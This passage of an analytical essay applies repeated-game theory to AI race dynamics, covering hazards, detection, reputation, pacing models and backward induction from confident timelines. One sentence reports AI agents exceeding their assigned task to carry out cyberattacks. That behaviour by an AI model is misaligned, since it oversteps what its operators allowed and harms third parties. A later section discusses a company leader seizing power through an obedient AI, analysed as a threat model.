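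The states can make a deal in which the leader gives the laggard one unit of older knowledge after each discovery, and the laggard does no research in return. If either state breaks the deal, both stop cooperating for good, as in grim trigger. In one of the draft's examples, the discount factor is 0.95, research succeeds 40% of the time, and a discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. Only the leader does research under the deal, so transformative AI has a 4% chance of arriving each period, and the expected wait is 25 periods. This lowers the effective discount factor to about 0.91.

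By the standard of the simple game, a hazard this low should leave plenty of room for restraint. But in this example restraint also depends on the laggard being able to threaten the leader, and the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard prefers to try to overtake. With a lead of three or more, the leader has too little to fear from a race and stops sharing. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every gap for the same reason.

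They also consider a deal in which the leader pays the laggard money instead of sharing knowledge. The leader then pulls further ahead with every discovery, until it could stop paying without starting a race. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing again before then. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying even earlier, and so on, until neither will agree to the deal at the start. This happens when discoveries are frequent, because the laggard can then predict quite well when the payments will stop, even though transformative AI is probably far off and nobody knows its date. Restraint can therefore unravel from any foreseeable point at which one side loses its power to retaliate.

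In Root's model, the United States and China already sabotage each other in the one-shot game, and repeated play sharpens their competition. His result is compatible with the deal in Stafford and Trager's model, where the two states can also race from the start.

### Breaches that nobody sees

Repetition does not encourage restraint if the players never learn what the others did. A company whose breaches always stay secret faces the same incentives in every round as it would in a single round. Askell and colleagues concede that their analysis assumes perfect knowledge of what others do, and that it may be unclear what counts as breaking a vague agreement.

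Detection doesn't have to be certain, though. Suppose that a company's rival detects a breach in any given month with probability q, never makes a false accusation, and can't tell from its own results that something is wrong. Breaking the commitment for a month gains 2. If the rival detects it, the company loses 2 in every later month, which is worth 2e/(1 − e) today if e is the monthly effective discount factor. Restraint pays if

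q × 2e/(1 − e) ≥ 2

and therefore

q ≥ (1 − e)/e.

At a yearly hazard of 10%, a 1.3% chance of detection each month is enough to sustain cooperation. At 50% the chance has to be 6.4%, and at 90% about 22%. If q is zero, cooperation fails however patient the companies are. The required chances are low because the temptation to cheat in this game is modest and the punishment never ends. If the prize for cheating came all at once, detection would have to be much better. False alarms would also make cooperation harder to sustain, since a single mistaken accusation sets off grim trigger and ends cooperation between two honest companies.

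*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams developing AI over a number of rounds. A team that skips safety precautions may be found out, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing in that round. Because this penalty falls in the same round as the breach, it discourages skipping precautions even if later rounds are unlikely. The market imposes the penalty, so it doesn't depend on the rival's willingness to retaliate.

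In their first test of the deal under one-sided secrecy, Stafford and Trager let the laggard do research that the leader can't see at all. The laggard can't make much use of secret discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose the research. For some parameter values the laggard has no reason to cheat, because it gets the leader's older knowledge free and would have to pay for its own research. This is more likely if accidents are frequent or harmful, or if transformative AI is many periods away, so short timelines make secret research more tempting.

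In the second test the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one unit of knowledge on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but if an honest leader makes no discoveries for a while, it may have nothing new to share. The laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal collapses.

### Reputations that need time

A company may also show restraint to build a reputation with regulators and customers who don't yet trust it. That takes time, and the game may end first. Luo (2025), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies a long-lived player who meets a succession of short-lived ones. The short-lived players don't know whether the long-lived player is committed to a certain way of behaving or is only calculating. In standard models, a patient long-lived player profits from imitating the committed type until the others believe it is committed. In Luo's model,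 the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends for good, after which the long-lived player gets nothing.

Luo finds that a reputation can then be useless even to a player who doesn't discount the future at all and whose actions are all visible to the others, because the game may well end before the others are convinced. The same limit appears in the simple formula, where a perfectly patient player facing a hazard of 50% has an effective discount factor of only 0.5.

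Reputation works again in Luo's model under two conditions. The effective discount factor must be high enough to make good behaviour worthwhile if others reward it, and the short-lived players must act the same way whenever they hold the same beliefs about the long-lived one. Luo applies this to a version of the chain-store game in which giving in to a competitor may put the store out of business. If giving in is dangerous enough and the competitors' behaviour depends only on their beliefs, the store always fights and nobody enters. Without the condition on the competitors' behaviour, other equilibria exist in which the store does very badly because, given what the players expect, it gains by giving in at the start, even though doing so will probably end the game.

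Reputation also complicates multiplying patience and survival into a single effective discount factor. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), patience and expected lifespan have different effects. If a player's expected lifespan grows while its patience stays fixed, the player gets roughly the lowest payoff that others can force on it, even if nearly all players of its kind are honest. If patience grows in step with lifespan, this happens only when the share of honest players is below a certain cutoff. A longer expected future therefore doesn't always make a good reputation more valuable, and a regulator can't rely on the effective discount factor alone to predict whether longer timelines would make AI companies more careful of their reputations.

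## The view that a shared danger ahead gives rivals a reason to hold back

The simple formulas for an uncertain end assume an outside hazard, one that stays the same whatever the companies do. For two AI companies, it might be the chance that a third company or a foreign government builds transformative AI first. An outside hazard shortens the future the companies can expect, and holding back can't restore it. But a self-caused hazard grows with the companies' own speed, because racing raises the chance of a disaster that would ruin them along with everyone else. Slowing down then lengthens a company's own expected future, so it has a selfish reason to hold back even if nobody would punish it for racing.

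The strength of that reason depends on what the rival does. Suppose two companies each make a permanent choice between going slowly, which earns 1 a year, and racing, which earns 1.5. Both discount the future at 5% a year, and each company that races adds 4 percentage points to the yearly hazard of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. A company's total payoff is its yearly profit divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard.

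| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 20, 20 | 11.1, 16.7 |
| **A races** | 16.7, 11.1 | 11.5, 11.5 |

If B goes slowly, A does better by going slowly too (20 instead of 16.7). If B races, A does better by racing (11.5 instead of 11.1), because B has already shortened the future that A would be protecting. Each company wants to hold back as long as it is confident that the other will, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

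An outside hazard of 10% a year changes the game:

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 6.7, 6.7 | 5.3, 7.9 |
| **A races** | 7.9, 5.3 | 6.5, 6.5 |

Now A does better by racing, whatever B does, although both companies would prefer to go slowly together. With these numbers, any outside hazard between 3% and 11% produces a prisoner's dilemma. Above 11%, so little of the future is left to protect that both companies prefer racing to going slowly together.

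Some leaders of AI companies have described preferences like those in the first table. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

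### Amodei's case for pacing

Eight months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow down. He still believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He thinks that not building it would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. Commercial competition makes the risks worse. He had hoped that careful companies could make safety something to compete on, but over the preceding months he became convinced that companies had to improve their models more slowly as well as spend more on preventing risks, so that prevention could keep up.

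The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which could speed up progress further. The second is that OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and carried out cyberattacks in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, more capable misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

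His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether the company does what it claims. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

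In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, so he sees much of the hazard as self-caused. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster.

A shared danger reverses the usual effect of short timelines. In an ordinary repeated game, a leader who expects the game to end soon has less reason to hold back, but one who expects a disaster soon has more reason to do so if they believe that going slower would make it less likely. A leader can hold both beliefs, so the effect of short timelines depends partly on what the leader expects to happen.

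Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would benefit the leader. A formal model could be used to study whether self-interested rivals could agree on a slowdown without a guarantee that they would keep their positions.

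### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second model by the two economists who wrote *Racing to Ruin*, examines Amodei's proposal. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

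There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The risk may grow as the firm moves further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't make a firm safe at once, because its existing models stay above the threshold until safety research catches up.

Before a disaster, a firm's profits grow at α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed, where α is larger than β. If both firms race, profits grow at α − β. If both move at the safety threshold, speed g ("pacing" in the paper), profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger.

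The cutoffs are easiest to derive if the hazard has the same value λ everywhere above the threshold. Suppose both firms start on the threshold with a profit of 1 and discount the future at rate r. Growth offsets discounting, so pacing together forever is worth

1/(r − g(α − β))

to each firm, and racing together forever is worth

1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

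The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the firms get from racing together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing. A firm that races alone faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much, so its rival can't make racing worse than pacing.

A higher cutoff determines whether a permanent race is also an equilibrium. Suppose a firm with a small lead is on the safety threshold, and its rival will race whatever happens. By pacing for a short time, the leader avoids the hazard λ during that time. It also ends up with less capability than it would have had, which costs it profit growth of (1 − g)α. Slowing down alone therefore pays if

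λ > (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table uses a discount rate of 3, as in one of the paper's examples.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

The unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit is twenty years, the discount rate is 15% a year and the cutoffs are yearly hazards of 2.5% and 5%. These numbers only illustrate the model and are not estimates for the AI industry.

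At hazards between the cutoffs, a firm's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example with a hazard equivalent to 0.9, the leader has a capability of 0.20, exactly on the threshold, and the follower has 0.10. If the leader paces until the follower catches up and both then race, the leader gets 0.3396. It gets 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races. But if both firms would pace for good after the follower caught up, the leader would get about 0.37 by slowing down, so it should.

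In the pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead. The follower races until it catches up, and both slow down only after that. The leader would prefer a slowdown that kept it ahead, but the follower would have more reason to reject it.

Pacing also has to begin early enough. If two tied firms are already above the threshold and the hazard is 0.9, then with a time unit of twenty years, they will pause only if safety research can catch up within about two and a half years. If it needs longer, they would lose too much growth by waiting and still face danger, so they keep racing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but doesn't guarantee it. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

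When the hazard never exceeds the higher cutoff, the threat of retaliation can still sustain pacing. Under a grim trigger strategy, each firm paces until its rival races, and then races permanently. This can work from a tie on the threshold whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing. The threat is credible because racing is each firm's best response to a rival that races. Above the higher cutoff, a firm can have reason to pace even without such a threat. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and pacing would be easier if they also cared about harm to others.

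### Patience and an outside hazard

The discount rate r doesn't appear in either cutoff. With a constant hazard, a more patient firm cares more about the profit growth from racing and more about the disaster that would end it, and the two effects cancel. (In the game at the start of this section, racing brings its whole gain at once, so impatience does favour it.)

Patience matters if the danger grows as the firms move further above the threshold, because a race is then most dangerous late on and patient firms give that period more weight. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard. The effective hazard replaces λ in the comparison with the two cutoffs. Greater patience raises it, which favours pacing.

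The model has no outside hazard, but a constant one would act like greater impatience, as it does in the simpler games. Such a hazard would not affect whether the firms can sustain pacing if the danger above the threshold is constant, but it would make pacing harder if that danger is rising.

For example, suppose the hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above the threshold, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9 at a discount rate of 3. An outside hazard of about 3.5 lowers the effective hazard to 0.5, the lower cutoff. With a time unit of twenty years, that outside hazard is about 17% a year, or an expected wait of just under six years. If the firms expect an outsider to end the game sooner than that, they can't sustain pacing, even though racing is as dangerous as before. Two American companies that take their shared danger seriously might still race if they both expect a Chinese company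 to overtake them soon.

### Models that rivals can't see

Companies often use powerful AI systems internally before they release them. In an extension of the same model, a firm's capability becomes visible, and starts to bring profit and danger, only after a fixed lag. A firm can therefore race in secret until the lag has passed. By then it has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, which its rival can't erase by racing in response.

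How much the lag matters depends on the hazard. Below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing even with a very short lag, and above the higher one they can sustain it with any lag. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. In the constant-hazard example, with a time unit of twenty years, the longest tolerable lag is about 21 months at a hazard of 3% a year and 12 years at 4.5%. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, these lags would shrink to about two months and fifteen months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan, could help by reporting on internal models before release.

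### When a firm can only stop for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two models, a firm advances at a constant speed until it stops, and then it can't start again. Only development is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they can enjoy their profits safely.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, backward induction supports restraint. At some point, the added danger from pushing further would outweigh the added profit for a firm, even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. So in every equilibrium, neither firm goes further.

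A shared danger may not make rivals hold back if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped. In one of the paper's examples, stopping together at once is worth 10 to each firm, and racing forever is worth only about 1.2 because a disaster would come after one unit of time on average. Racing forever is still an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. A firm that stopped would fall behind, and its rival would probably cause a disaster before hearing of the stop. With faster news, nobody races forever, but each firm would rather stop second, so both may go somewhat too far, by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

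Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be irrational, in which case it never stops. With an average delay of two units of time, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks the other is less than about 9% likely to be rational. Between 9% and 17%, stopping together is possible, but so is a race to disaster. Above 17%, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and the chance that they do falls as each becomes more confident that the other is rational. The thresholds are low because, in this example, stopping together is worth much more than racing.

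Faster news can also make matters worse. Suppose each firm thinks the other is about 8% likely to be rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, both may stop together, since waiting for proof that the other has stopped is dangerous. If news arrives somewhat faster, the risk of waiting is low enough that each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof, so neither stops. A firm benefits from stopping first and relying on the other to follow only when the average delay falls below about 0.56. An inspection scheme that halves the delay could therefore end an arrangement that relied on both firms stopping on an agreed date.

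### How much a common pace might save

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the gap between racing and a common pace. The model follows three laboratories through a "takeoff" period, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all three, but arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

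In Gan's model, the racing laboratories get through takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the probability to about 6%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than deriving them from evidence. He also assumes that the racing laboratories use 50% of their computing power for capability research, and sets the reward for arriving early at a level that makes them choose to. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how fast real companies would race, only to explore what could drive them to race that fast and how far a common rule might slow them.

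Delay is useful in the model because safety knowledge builds up over time. If it didn't, an extra month would only mean another month of exposure, and the laboratories would not choose to slow down, whether they were racing or setting a common rule. Amodei's condition that companies use the extra time well is therefore essential.

To see why the laboratories race, suppose one of the three considers arriving a month later. It would lose 0.25% of its payoff through discounting and another 2.5% because it would be less likely to win. If all three delayed, the total hazard over the takeoff would fall by some amount V, but if only one does, it falls by V/3. The laboratory therefore slows down only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means V must be at least about 8.3%. A common rule would delay all three and leave their odds of winning unchanged, so the delay would be worthwhile if V were only 0.25%.

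| | Required V for a month's delay | Share spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Prize, but each laboratory counts all the hazard it causes | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the reward for arriving early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. This share depends on the order of the changes. If the laboratories first take into account all the hazard they cause, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the reward afterwards closes only 39% of the same gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead, removing the reward closes 69% of the gap when it comes first and 20% when it comes second, an average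 of 44%. The contest for the prize matters a great deal in every case, but 91% is the most favourable estimate of its effect.

A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less. If it adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

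The laboratories in the model choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they can't threaten to retaliate later. Credible threats could close part of the gap, but a faster takeoff would probably widen it. With the reward for arriving early held fixed, the laboratories put 95% of their computing power, the most the model allows, into capability research if takeoff at the baseline research share would last 9 or 12 months, and 33% if it would last 36 months. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each additional month of exposure is more dangerous and delay saves less. A shared danger can therefore do less to slow companies down when they expect AI to improve very quickly.

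### A leader who expects to win safely

In all three models, the disaster ruins the company that causes it. The risk of a shared disaster deters reckless speed, but it does not deter a leader who expects to win control safely, because a successful seizure of power is a disaster only for everyone else.

Suppose such an attempt ends in a shared disaster with probability d, and otherwise brings the leader a prize worth W years of ordinary benefits. Holding back is worth V in the same units. The danger deters the leader if

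(1 − d)W < V

and therefore

d > 1 − V/W.

If the leader discounts at 5% a year and expects to wait ten years for transformative AI, V is 6.7. The chance of disaster must then exceed 33% to deter the leader from pursuing a prize worth 10 years of benefits, and 93% for a prize worth 100 years. If the expected wait is one year, V is only 0.95, and the thresholds rise to about 91% and 99%. So fear of an accident can discourage a modest grab under long timelines, but it does little to prevent a large one under short timelines.

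Whether a leader holds back depends on their own estimate of the danger. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* agree on the hazard, but a real leader may believe that their own company is careful and its rivals are not. For that leader, the shared danger is a reason to win quickly, before someone less careful does. Amodei's plan includes a milder form of this concern: he argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Others may think mainly about the prize. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins".

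Better safety research also has opposite effects on the two temptations. It makes pacing easier for companies that fear an accident. But a leader who wants to seize power needs an AI system that follows orders, so the attempt becomes less risky for the leader once researchers know how to build such a system. An embedded evaluator who checks how fast and how carefully a company trains its models might find nothing wrong, because the leader plans to misuse a model that works as intended.

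## When an uncertain end has the effect of a known one

Restraint can disappear from the first round even if nobody knows when dealings will end. This happens if everyone knows a last possible date, and it can happen without one if everyone is confident enough about roughly when the end will come. In both cases the players foresee a time when the future will be worth too little to restrain anyone, and they reason backward from it.

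### A last possible date

Bruttel and colleagues' game lasted 7 to 17 rounds. Lengths of 11, 12 and 13 rounds had a 4% chance each, and the other eight lengths had an 11% chance each. The hazard, which is the chance that the game ends in a given round if it gets that far, is therefore zero for the first six rounds and 11% in round 7. It reaches 25% in round 14, 33% in round 15, 50% in round 16 and 100% in round 17.

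With a constant hazard, cooperation would require a discount factor of about 0.44 for one player and 0.54 for the other. The chance of another round is above both thresholds for most of the game, and is still two-thirds in round 15, but backward induction from round 17 removes cooperation from the start. *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1987) reaches the same conclusion for prisoner's dilemmas that are sure to end but have no fixed length.

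The bound has to be certain, though. Take two AI companies with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that value next year's payoffs at 95% of this year's. Suppose they think there is a chance p that the supposed last year will pass without transformative AI, and that their dealings will then go on indefinitely. A breach in that year gains 2 and puts at risk 2 in every later year, which is worth

p × 0.95 × 2/(1 − 0.95) = 38p.

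Restraint is worthwhile even in the supposed last year if p, the probability that the bound is wrong, is at least 5.3%. A company can have reason to keep its promises if it is 94% sure of the bound, but not if it is 96% sure.

### From a timeline to yearly hazards

Few people name a year after which transformative AI can't arrive. A timeline usually gives a cumulative chance for each year, such as 10% by the end of next year and 50% by the end of the year after. If F(t) is the chance that it arrives by the end of year t, the hazard in year t is

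h(t) = (F(t) − F(t − 1))/(1 − F(t − 1)).

The hazard in a given year is the chance that transformative AI arrives in that year, divided by the chance that it hasn't arrived before then. Suppose someone gives it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of year three and a 90% chance by the end of year four. The chance that it arrives in year four is then 40%, and the chance that it hasn't arrived before year four is 50%, so the hazard in year four is 40/50, or 80%.

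Two forecasts can have the same median date and still imply very different hazards. The table compares a diffuse forecast and a confident one, both with a median of three years. The companies choose at the start of each year, and the effective discount factor is 0.95 times the chance that their dealings last through the year.

| Year | Diffuse: arrival by year's end | Hazard | Factor | Confident: arrival by year's end | Hazard | Factor |
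|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 0.75 | 2% | 2% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 37% | 21% | 0.75 | 10% | 8% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 50% | 21% | 0.75 | 50% | 44% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 60% | 21% | 0.75 | 90% | 80% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 69% | 21% | 0.75 | 98% | 80% | 0.19 |

After year five, the hazard stays at 21% in the diffuse forecast and at 80% in the confident one. Both companies hold the same forecast, and this is common knowledge.

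### Why the confident forecast removes restraint

Under the diffuse forecast, the factor is always about 0.75, well above the threshold of 0.5, so grim trigger can sustain restraint for as long as dealings last.

Under the confident forecast, cooperation is impossible from year four on. A company that keeps its commitment in any of those years gives up at least 1 point, whatever its rival does. The most that good behaviour could earn it afterwards is 5 a year instead of the 1 a year it can always secure by breaking. That difference of 4 a year is worth

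4 × (0.19 + 0.19² + …) ≈ 0.94

today, which is less than 1. No reward or punishment can make up for what the company gives up, so both break their commitments in year four and in every later year.

Backward induction then removes restraint from years three, two and one as well, although the factors in those three years are all above 0.5.

A company could easily miss this, because restraint looks better in year one. Keeping the commitment forever against a rival that follows grim trigger is then worth 9.8, and breaking it at once is worth 7.3. But that comparison holds only if both companies still keep their commitments in year four, when breaking them would be worth more (5.2) than keeping them (3.7).

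The difference isn't due to the confident forecast having fewer expected rounds (about 3.5, against 4.8 in the diffuse one). Restraint is still possible with only about two expected rounds if the hazard is constant at just under 47%.

Backward induction would also remove restraint from year one if the confident forecast's hazards began twenty years later, putting the median 23 years away. So in theory, confidence about the date can reduce restraint more than its nearness does. In practice nearness matters too, because the induction takes three steps in the original forecast and 23 in the postponed one.

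Faster responses can prevent the unraveling. If rivals can see a breach and respond within a month, each round lasts a month, and a yearly hazard of 80% becomes a monthly hazard of about 12.5%. The monthly factor is about 0.87. Even under the confident forecast, restraint holds if the detection lag is at most about five months. If rivals could check every month, a company's confidence would undermine restraint only if it expected the end within a window of weeks or a few months.

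### What people expect if the date passes

Under the confident forecast, companies that expected transformative AI in year three and were still waiting in year ten would give it an 80% chance of arriving within the next twelve months. Many people would instead have concluded by then that the forecast was wrong.

Suppose the companies keep the confident forecast for the first four years, but both expect the hazard to fall to 14% if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. Losing 2 a year from year five onwards is equivalent to losing 10.9 at the start of year five. In year four, the companies multiply this by 0.19, which gives about 2.1, slightly more than the gain of 2 from a breach. In year three, a breach puts at risk 2 in year four plus that 2.1. Multiplied by 0.53, this comes to about 2.2, again slightly more than the gain. Restraint is easier still to sustain in years one and two, so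 it can last from the start.

The two versions give the same probabilities for the first four years and differ only in the remaining one case in ten, but that difference determines whether the companies can cooperate today. A modest loss of confidence isn't enough to make cooperation possible. If the hazard fell only to 21%, the threat in year four would be worth about 1.5, and mutual restraint would fail that year.

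A dangerous period therefore doesn't always prevent cooperation in the years before it, but it does if the players expect no later cooperation that they could lose. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) describes a related result by Baye and Jansen (1996). In their model, the discount factor varies at random, and the players learn its current value before each round. They can defect when it is low and return to cooperation when it is high, provided that very low values are rare enough.

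### Hazards that keep rising

An endless game can also unravel when the effective discount factor never falls very low. Benoît and Krishna use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives 2, mutual defection 0, and exploiting a cooperator x, while the exploited player loses 3. The discount factor in round t is

1/2 + γ^t/2

where γ is a number below 1. It starts near 1 if γ is close to 1, and gradually falls towards 0.5.

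If x is 5, the players never cooperate, however close γ is to 1. With γ = 0.99, for example, the factor stays above the threshold of 0.6 for the first 160 rounds but eventually settles below it. Restraint fails in those later rounds, and therefore in the earlier ones too. If x is 4, the threshold is 0.5, the factor never falls below it, and sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome. Benoît and Krishna conclude that whether an uncertain end acts like a known one depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities.

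Confidence about the date likewise removes restraint only when the gain from breaking a commitment is large enough. If a company gained only 0.4 instead of 2, it would lose more from later punishment than it gained, even at a factor of 0.19, and restraint could survive.

Some forecasts remove the incentive for restraint whatever the size of the temptation. *The Classification of Continuation Probabilities* (Jones, 1995) calls the chances of continuing "quasifinite" if they leave constant defection as the only equilibrium in which players would carry out their threats. Games with a known last round are one example. *The effect of punishment duration of trigger strategies and quasifinite continuation probabilities* (Jones, 1999) makes clear that the definition covers every prisoner's dilemma, whatever its payoffs. The confident forecast isn't quasifinite, because companies could still resist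 a gain of 0.4. But if the chance of continuing falls towards zero, every fixed temptation eventually becomes too large to deter, and cooperation unravels from that point.

Arribas and Urbano (2000), in *Repeated Games with Probabilistic Horizon*, give a test for whether an uncertain end has the effect of a known one. They divide the probability that the game ends in one round by the probability that it ends in the round before, and track this ratio over time. In the diffuse forecast the ratio is always about 0.79, which corresponds to a hazard of 21%. In the later years of the confident forecast it is 0.2, which corresponds to a hazard of 80%. If the ratio falls to zero, the hazard rises to 100%, and players who choose from a fixed list of actions can't cooperate.

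An ordinary bell curve fails this test, however wide it is. Suppose both companies expect transformative AI in 20 years, with a standard deviation of five years. The yearly hazard first exceeds the cutoff of about 47% in year 36, and the companies give themselves only about a 1-in-740 chance of still dealing with each other by then. Yet the hazard keeps rising after that, so in theory they have no strategic reason for restraint today. It would be odd for a leader to break a promise now because of what would happen in such an unlikely year. This is a reason to distrust the induction when it starts from the far tail of a forecast, where a bell curve may be only a convenient summary of someone's views.

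### Restraint that can shrink gradually

The companies have so far had only two choices, to keep a commitment or break it. In *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995) study games in which the discount factor falls to zero and find that cooperation can survive if players can adjust their behaviour by small amounts.

To see why, suppose each company chooses how much safety work to do, from 0 (none) to 1 (all that it promised). Doing x costs the company x² and benefits its rival by 2x. In a single round both would choose 0 and get nothing, though each would get 1 if both did all the work.

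A company that cuts its safety work from x to 0 gains x². If its rival responds by doing no safety work either, the company loses 2x − x² in each later round. At x = 1, it gains 1 and then loses 1 a round. At x = 0.1, it gains 0.01 and then loses 0.19 a round. As x shrinks, the gain shrinks much faster than the loss, so even a very small discount factor can support a little restraint. In the two-choice game, by contrast, the gain can't fall below a fixed size.

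Because of this, restraint under the confident forecast weakens as the likely date approaches instead of vanishing from the start. At a factor of 0.19, the companies can sustain up to 38% of the promised safety work from year four on. The threat of losing that is enough to support 63% in year three and all of the promised work in years one and two.

If the discount factor keeps falling, the amount of restraint has to fall with it. Let x₀ be the restraint in the first round and δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on the factors between successive rounds. Losing the rival's safety work next round costs at least x(t+1), so a company resists the temptation if

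x(t)² ≤ δ(t+1) × x(t+1).

Suppose the factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Restraint levels of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on then satisfy the condition exactly. In the first round, for example, (1/4)² = 1/2 × 1/8. The companies can cooperate for as long as the game lasts, but with less restraint each round.

The factors can also fall too fast. Taking logarithms turns the square in the condition into a doubling. Working through the rounds one after another then gives

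ln x₀ ≤ (ln δ₁)/2 + (ln δ₂)/4 + (ln δ₃)/8 + …

Each logarithm is negative, and if their sum goes to minus infinity, x₀ must be zero. According to Benoît and Krishna, a finite sum is also the general condition. Bernheim and Dasgupta prove that it is necessary and sufficient for some cooperation to survive in an important class of games, those with smooth payoffs and a one-shot equilibrium that players could jointly improve on.

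The condition is mild. Factors that halve each round satisfy it, as do those implied by a bell curve. Factors of 0.1, 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.00000001, each the square of the one before, violate it. A known last round also violates it, because the factor is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Small adjustments can therefore preserve restraint under almost any uncertain end, but not when the last round is known.

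Benoît and Krishna add that a little cooperation near the end can support much more before it. If the players are patient for long enough before the factors start to fall, the threat of losing that later cooperation prevents unraveling, and almost any outcome becomes possible in the earlier period.

How far this applies to AI companies depends on what they are tempted to do. They can cut safety testing by 5% or delay a release by a week, but a leader's seizure of a country or the theft of a rival's most valuable model is largely all-or-nothing. The finer choices also don't help if rivals can't tell whether a company did 38% of the promised testing or 20%.

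### When the end is almost common knowledge

These results all assume that the companies' forecast is common knowledge. Game theorists, including Samuelson in *A note on uncertainty and cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1987), have long asked whether uncertainty could make cooperation possible in a finite game. Neyman's theorem, in *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999), shows that a tiny departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds, T, is enough for players to approximate in equilibrium any outcome that gives them at least what they could secure for themselves.

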